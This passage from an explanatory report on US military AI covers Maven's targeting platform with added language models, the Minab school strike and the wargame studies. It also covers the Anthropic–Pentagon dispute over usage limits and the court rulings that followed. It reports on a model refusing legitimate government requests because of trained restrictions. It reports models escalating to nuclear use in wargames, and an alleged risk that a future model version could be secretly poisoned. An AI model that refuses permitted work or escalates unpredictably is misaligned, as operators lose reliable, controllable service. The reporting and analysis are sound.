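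The part of the compromise on research and testing includes autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and a section on the testing director's deputies and annual reports. None of its section headings mentions human judgment or the review of autonomous weapons. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate's rules elsewhere in the bill, since the House committee, for instance, had placed its section on autonomous and AI-enabled systems in a later part. The compromise still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Until a new law takes effect, the Pentagon can keep revising Directive 3000.09 on its own.

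## Maven, a narrow targeting system that took in a general model

The US military already relies on planning software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war on Iran. It began with image recognition, a narrow task, and later added a general-purpose language model.

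Project Maven is the drone-video program from 2017, while the Maven Smart System is a platform that the data company Palantir built under that program. The platform covers most of the work between spotting a possible target and attacking it.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

Google was an early contractor but withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its employees protested, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Palantir soon stepped in. By then the vision models were already in use. They had arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

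The military first spoke publicly about computer vision's part in individual strikes in early 2024, when a Central Command official said it had helped identify targets in Iraq. Those strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty.

Recognizing objects solved only part of the problem. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. The platform combines the data on one map, and Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

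| Part of the system | What it does | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models | Mark possible targets in drone and satellite images, for analysts to confirm or correct | Officials have confirmed their use in strikes |
| Shared map | Combines images, radar, intercepted signals and documents | Officials have demonstrated it |
| Recommendation algorithm | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Officials have demonstrated it |
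| Language model | Answers questions, searches documents, looks for patterns and suggests plans | Palantir's documents describe the tools, but most details of their use in Iran come from unnamed sources |

In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a person picks the target, chooses among the ranked options and orders the strike. The same screen then shows video of the result.

### Adding a language model

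In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to the Maven Smart System. Claude was the first frontier model on those networks.

A vision model might detect forty trucks at a depot. With a language model, an officer can also ask how that compares with last month, what the enemy may be preparing and how to respond. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. They also do clerical work, such as looking up the rules for sharing intelligence with allies. Al-Monitor points out that many more people can use the system because they can question it in ordinary language.

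It is hard to tell how much speed the language model adds. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that such models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Outsiders can't check either figure. The exercises with 20 people mostly took place before Palantir announced the Claude partnership, so the map and the vision models probably account for much of the improvement.

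### The war on Iran

Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the opening day, February 28, and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Vision of Humanity. The first-day figure averages one target every 86 seconds, though each target may have received more attention than that, since many teams work at once and planners had probably prepared some targets before the war. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed in March that AI tools were reducing work that once took hours or days to seconds, and said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

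According to The Decoder, *The Washington Post* reported that the Maven system with Claude inside it had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. OODA Loop attributes the account of Maven's targeting role to three people familiar with the system. The reports describe what the whole system produced, so it is unclear whether Claude proposed any targets or only summarized and sorted what other components had found.

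The most detailed official statement came from a lawsuit against xAI, the maker of Grok, over a data center's gas turbines. In June the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss the case. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, swore in a declaration that a government version of Grok was "deployed in Maven Smart Systems" for work that included targeting, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). Stanley also said US forces had hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

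Press accounts differ on what Stanley credited for those strikes. Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, attributes them to the chatbot, while SpaceWar's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* attributes them to the Maven platform. The second is more plausible. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI, and CSIS identifies Anthropic as the company behind Maven's language model up to that point. If Anthropic's Claude was the only model connected, Grok could hardly have done much in the first four days. The government also had reason to stress Grok's importance, because it was arguing that the lawsuit threatened national security. Still, eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own.

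### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, an airstrike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that a UN mission put the toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

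The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26.

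Everything known about the investigation's conclusions therefore comes from press reports. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline mentions only the last of these. O'Connor also cites reports of ignored warnings.

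Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that Anthropic did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. Amodei's answer is believable, because a developer may be unable to see how a customer uses its model on a classified network. But it also means Anthropic could not have noticed a problem with Claude's advice.

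The reported causes call for different remedies. If a target file described the building as it had been years earlier, the error existed before any AI processed the file, and the military needs to recheck old records. If people ignored a warning, the fault lies with them. If officers relied too much on AI, they could have checked the target but trusted the system's output instead. All of these may have happened. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Even if that is right, the recommendation could have come from an old database entry that no AI model had produced.

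Mistakes like this also happen without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past cases were often caused by "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, which leaves very little time to review each one. The present evidence gives reason to suspect that speed contributed to the deaths at Minab, but nobody outside the investigation can say that a language model did.

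### Why neither kind of rule fits

Testers can check Maven's vision models against labeled images, much as they would a missile seeker, but the results hold only for similar images. Curt Langlotz, a Stanford professor of radiology and data science, notes in *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* that medical AI's performance can change dramatically with new sources of data (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026). That is a concern for Maven too, because its first models learned from thousands of hours of footage from Somalia. But testers can label new images from Iran and run the test again.

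A language model in the same system can undermine those results without altering the vision model at all. Suppose the vision model mislabels 5 percent of objects and the analysts who check its work catch four out of five mistakes. One label in a hundred is then wrong:

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01

Now suppose the analysts first read a fluent summary that calls the site a military depot. They look less carefully and catch only two out of five mistakes:

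0.05 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.03

The error rate has tripled, and a test of the vision model alone would not detect the increase. A good summary could equally make the analysts more alert and lower the rate. The only way to find out which effect the summary has is to test the analysts and both models together.

The language model's own errors, such as leaving out the one report that mentions a school, are harder to count. Its advice can also vary. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found that Microsoft Copilot summarized military texts well but gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now far behind the best models, so the study is weak evidence about how much the advice of current models varies.

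Investigators can trace a vision error to a particular frame, its label and the analyst who approved it. To trace a piece of advice, they would need the officer's question, the documents the model searched, the model's version and its answer. They would also need to know what the officer would have decided without the advice, which no log can record.

A rule for general-purpose models also has gaps. A developer can test a model before release, but without the classified data or knowledge of how officers will combine its answers with other tools. Palantir says its software works with many language models, so the Pentagon can replace the model and keep the platform. If the platform were approved based on tests with Claude, those tests would reveal little about how it performs with Grok.

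The Pentagon divided responsibility for Maven along this split. From 2022, NGA produced Maven's vision models while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) managed the platform's text functions. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered CDAO to take over the whole platform and made Maven a permanent program with its own budget line. A single office can now test the vision and text functions together more easily, but the directive's senior review still doesn't apply as long as an operator selects the targets.

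A useful test would give targeting teams past cases whose correct answers are known, including civilian buildings near bases and outdated records. Only some of the teams would have the language model. Testers would count how many unlawful or mistaken targets reached a commander for approval. The test would be expensive and could not cover every situation, but it would measure the error that kills people. Lewis also wants the military to assess strikes afterward, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

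### Language models in wargames

Researchers have used wargames to study how language models handle military decisions. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the best-known recent experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model could choose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

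At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose to surrender or make concessions, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Full strategic attacks were rare. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a tester who had tried only open-ended games would have judged it much safer.

Earlier studies had similar findings. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model play eight countries. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly behaved like the experts but could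 be more aggressive, and their choices depended partly on how the researchers set up the simulation.

These results are weak evidence about Maven. Payne's models had the authority of a head of state, while Maven's model answers questions for analysts who work under commanders and lawyers. A model may also treat a fictional crisis as a game to win. The sample was only 21 games, and developers have since replaced all three models. But the effect of framing does carry over. If a deadline can change a model's choices so much, testers should check whether an officer's urgent wording changes the advice Maven's model gives about a target.

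### Narrow systems and civilian harm

Maven carried risks before it acquired a language model. In 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, its vision software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was about who was inside.

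Airwars' records from Somalia offer a broader but weaker comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), they list 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore can't establish that Maven caused the increase, but they don't support the claim that it made strikes safer.

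*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites Israel's Gospel and Lavender as tools for "high-precision targeting" and discusses them alongside foundation models. According to press investigations, each system had one job: Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender rated how likely a person was to be a militant.

The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to two of them, the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant early in the war, and it often bombed people in their homes.

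The officers also said that army staff had checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender about 90 percent accurate and approved its wide use. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 who were wrongly marked. One source said that the training data had counted some civil defense workers as Hamas operatives. If so, the 90 percent figure itself depended on a dubious definition of an operative.

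The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and calls Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and it denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the military's records.

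If the officers are right, Lavender had the fixed task and measured error rate that Maven's language model lacks, and people used it recklessly anyway. Much of the harm came from the number of bystanders the army was willing to kill and the few seconds it allowed for review. Special limits on general-purpose models would not have changed either decision.

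## Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause

Anthropic supplied Claude to the military under a usage policy that always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted both limits until late 2025, when it asked Anthropic to drop them. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government could do so.

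### From agreement to ultimatum

Anthropic and the Pentagon had good relations at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, signed a two-year agreement with the company, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one, and allowed them to analyze foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

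In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the clause department policy in an AI strategy memorandum. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put it in every contract for AI services, whether for narrow systems or general-purpose models. The clause changes little in a contract for software that only finds vehicles, but in a contract for Claude it covers any lawful task that anyone in the department later thinks of.

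Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, negotiated by email with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from December until early March. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

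Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's sworn statement, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

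Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the department makes military decisions but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

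The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the dispute was about who could rule those uses out, and no planned operation depended on it.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made two formal designations, both dated March 3, under separate laws. Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems but worded them differently.

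| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
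| What the law protects | National security systems | Certain information technology and the data on it |
| Which court ruled | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Against the Pentagon, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

Under either law, the secretary must find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, pointed out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement and chose a rarely used law instead.

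The designations were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. It also told the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under section 3252, contractors with a general license could also use it to write software for a national security system.

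Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. It had to file two cases because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

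### The San Francisco ruling

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them in public. In Lin's view, asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier an adversary of the United States.

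The ruling also depended on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery. The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Once the Pentagon has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what officers ask it. To change anything, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

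The government then cited the risk that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin replied that many software suppliers could hide something in an update. The government had also conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin's order rejected that as a ground for designation.

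Lin also found the process suspicious. Regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while also negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

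The decision does not give AI companies a right to limit military uses. Lin noted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. The company won because of how the government retaliated. A quiet decision to buy from another vendor would probably have survived a legal challenge.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in the Washington case, thought Lin had missed the practical problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer argued that a supplier creates uncertainty about operations when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical product.

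### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

That concern prevailed in Washington. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation in June. Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first. On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

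The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) focuses on what Claude might decline to do. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what a government user requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform when needed, and warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

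The legal question was whether an openly stated restriction can count as manipulation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, describes the majority's reading. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

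Henderson thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. On the majority's reading, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. The department could in principle apply this reading to many AI developers, because they commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The department would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work.

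The wording partly supports each side. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts, and lawyers often read such a phrase in light of the list, which favors Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". Because of that difference, both courts could be right about the statutes they interpreted.

The conflict over free speech is more direct. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he demanded that Anthropic agree to the clause and did not ask it to stay silent. But in his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk it posed had grown, so public criticism evidently played some part.

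The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic had a fair hearing. The majority found that the department had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received the determination itself on March 19, ten days after it sued.

The evidence that Claude might fail during an operation was weak. In the best-documented case of refusals, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in the operation. The company took no action to stop that use, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to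 it.

The underlying worry is still reasonable. A model can refuse a request because of training months earlier, without anyone at the company acting at the time. Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, which rules out sabotage during an operation but also prevents Anthropic from quickly removing an unwanted refusal.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the other case, the government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. For now, despite Anthropic's victory in San Francisco, the surviving designation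 bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in the department's work.

### The weapons limit

Amodei explained Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons by telling the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. A later model might be good enough to remove that reason, so the limit is closer to a safety warning than to a moral objection to such weapons.

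Anthropic's concern about reliability is well founded, because testers can't bound a general-purpose model's failure rate the way they can a missile seeker's. It is less clear why Anthropic should decide when the model is ready. Directive 3000.09 already requires tests and senior approval before the Pentagon fields most autonomous weapons. If Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic believes, it should fail those tests, and the contract limit would make no difference. Anthropic could tell the reviewers everything it knows about the model's failures and leave the decision to them.

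The best reply is that the department controls the directive and can rewrite it or waive the senior reviews. No US law bans autonomous weapons outright, so an "any lawful use" clause would allow whatever the revised policy allowed. A contract limit would still apply if the department lowered its own standards. The limit would be easier to defend if the two sides agreed on a task, a set of conditions and a maximum failure rate, and dropped the limit for that task once a model met the standard. This would make part of the dispute an engineering problem, although an agreement on one task would not settle the others.

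### The surveillance limit

The surveillance argument is different because a better model would make the problem worse. Anthropic believed that AI changes what is possible in surveilling Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Legislators and judges set many of the current rules when following one person took a lot of work, and the effort required protected people even where the law did not.

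Suppose an agency has lawfully bought location and purchase records on a million people. An analyst needs ten hours to work out from one person's records where they go and whom they meet. Doing this for everyone would take 10 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 5,000 analysts. If a model could do this for 50 cents a person, the total would be $500,000. The agency could then afford to profile everyone, even though holding each record might be as lawful as before.

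Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Better training could fix this reliability problem, but the argument from scale would remain until Congress or the courts changed the law.

The weakness of this argument is that Anthropic would be using a private contract to fill a gap in the law. Its limit binds only Claude's customers, and the Pentagon can get another model. A company's view of privacy may also differ from the public's. But companies often turn down lawful business, and Anthropic does not need a mandate from voters to decline this work, because it did not try to impose its limit on other suppliers.

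Narrow systems can carry out mass surveillance too. Face recognition does only one job, but a city that links it to thousands of cameras can follow people almost anywhere. The law has the same gap whichever tool an agency uses, but a general-purpose model makes the surveillance harder for outsiders to notice. An agency that wants a face recognition network has to ask for money, choose a supplier and install equipment, and each step gives legislators or journalists a chance to object. If the agency already has a general-purpose model and the data, an officer might be able to start the surveillance just by writing a new prompt.

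### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon mainly argues that Anthropic lacks the authority to limit how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces within limits set by Congress and the courts, but nobody elected Anthropic. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the president and the defense secretary are responsible for balancing the risks of AI in war. Most people would not want a weapons company to decide which wars the country fights, and an AI company has no better claim to make military decisions.

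But this argument does not justify everything the Pentagon did. It is a good reason to switch to a supplier with acceptable terms, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. It does not show that a company must sell on whatever terms the government wants, or that the government may punish it for refusing. The word "lawful" also leaves the executive branch a lot of discretion. In classified programs, the department's own lawyers usually decide what the law permits, and a court may never review their decision. Where Congress has passed no rule, the clause lets the department decide.

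The other argument is that a supplier's terms could make an operation fail. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an officer facing an incoming missile has no time to call a software company. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. The two sides could have avoided the problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance, such as one for defending a ship against missiles.

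The operational argument also treats contract terms and a model's behavior as the same thing. The two limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. If an officer broke them, Claude would not necessarily stop. Conversely, a company can sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests, because signing the clause does not change how the model was trained.

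A military worried about refusals therefore cannot rely on the clause. It should test the model with realistic requests, including urgent and violent ones, and require the developer to correct refusals that interfere with agreed uses. It should also keep a second model ready, because testers cannot try every request. These precautions make sense with any supplier, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms.

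### The missile maker's claim

A missile maker can refuse to sell to the Pentagon or warn that a guidance system does not work in heavy rain, but it does not normally have a say over targets after delivery. If Anthropic's only argument were that it understands its product best, the missile maker could say the same. The military would answer both by asking for the technical information and making the decision itself.

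Anthropic has a better argument that does depend on its model being general. A company that objects to cluster bombs can refuse to make them and still sell the military radios. It largely decides what it contributes to by choosing its products. Anthropic sells the same model for payroll, intelligence summaries and planning, and that model could also sort through Americans' private records. The company can't supply the model for some of these uses and not others unless it writes limits into a contract. A use limit lets Anthropic make roughly the same choice the other company makes when it decides what to build.

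Generality also strengthens the Pentagon's case. When a company declines to make cluster bombs, planners know exactly what they lack. But staff may use a general-purpose model for hundreds of tasks, so a limit can affect work that neither side anticipated when signing the contract. For example, an intelligence summary about a foreign network might include Americans who called it. Someone then has to decide whether the summary is foreign intelligence work, which Anthropic permitted, or the beginning of a kind of surveillance that Anthropic did not permit.

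Whether a system is general-purpose or narrow matters more for the form of the limits than for either side's basic principle. The parties can settle most questions about a narrow system when they choose the product, but with a general-purpose model they have to describe permitted uses in words and interpret those words later. The principles that elected governments should control the use of force and that suppliers may decline to sell apply to both missiles and chatbots. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a narrow targeting program that its maker had designed to reject certain locations could also "deny" a function, if it fell within the information technology that the law covers.

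### Vague policies and the role of Congress

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, has criticized AI companies' military usage policies for being vague. Anthropic's two limits have this problem. "Mass surveillance" could begin at a thousand people or a million, and might or might not include records that an agency bought legally. "Lethal autonomous warfare" might not cover a system in which an officer approves each target after a few seconds' thought. Vague terms let a company reassure the public while still being able to accept a contract, and they leave officers unsure what is allowed. The criticism also applies to the Pentagon's clause, which relies on the equally unsettled question of what is lawful.

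Other critics think AI companies invited the government's response. Anthropic and its competitors have warned for years that frontier models could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and have drawn on nuclear non-proliferation to argue for keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile states and criminals. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery argued in March 2026 that a government that took the nuclear comparison seriously would not let a private company keep independent control of the technology. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits that argument.

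This is plausible as an explanation but weaker as a justification. Non-proliferation is about who may have a weapon, and a company can want to keep a model from criminals without agreeing that an army may use it for everything. The nuclear precedent doesn't favor unlimited military control either. Congress took control of atomic energy in 1946 by passing a law that put a civilian commission in charge.

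Many people who disagree about Anthropic think Congress should settle the matter. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit, argued in Lawfare in early 2026 that legislators should write the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to the Pentagon or a supplier. A statute would apply to narrow systems as well as every company's models, and it would stay in force after a change of defense secretary or chief executive. It would also remove much of the conflict between the two contract terms. If Congress banned the military from using AI to track people in the United States, as the Senate committee's draft defense bill would, "any lawful use" would exclude that surveillance whoever supplied the model.

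A law would suit the surveillance limit better than the weapons limit. Legislators can decide how much privacy Americans should have without knowing which model the Pentagon uses, but they are badly placed to judge whether a particular version of Claude can tell a tank from a school bus. A weapons ban based on this year's models could also soon be out of date. Congress could instead require independent tests for weapons, set the standard of proof, and let people who can run the tests decide whether each system meets it.

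## What the other military AI contracts control

OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Google followed in April, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. All of these agreements use lawfulness as the basic standard for permitted use. The main known difference between them is who controls the safeguards around the models, though much of the contract text is secret.

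### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

OpenAI's published contract wording is weaker than this list. It lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause may rule out very little. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where existing rules require a person's approval.

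For intelligence work, the contract cites the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches; the National Security Act of 1947; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978; and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence agencies. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Domestic policing must comply with the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police.

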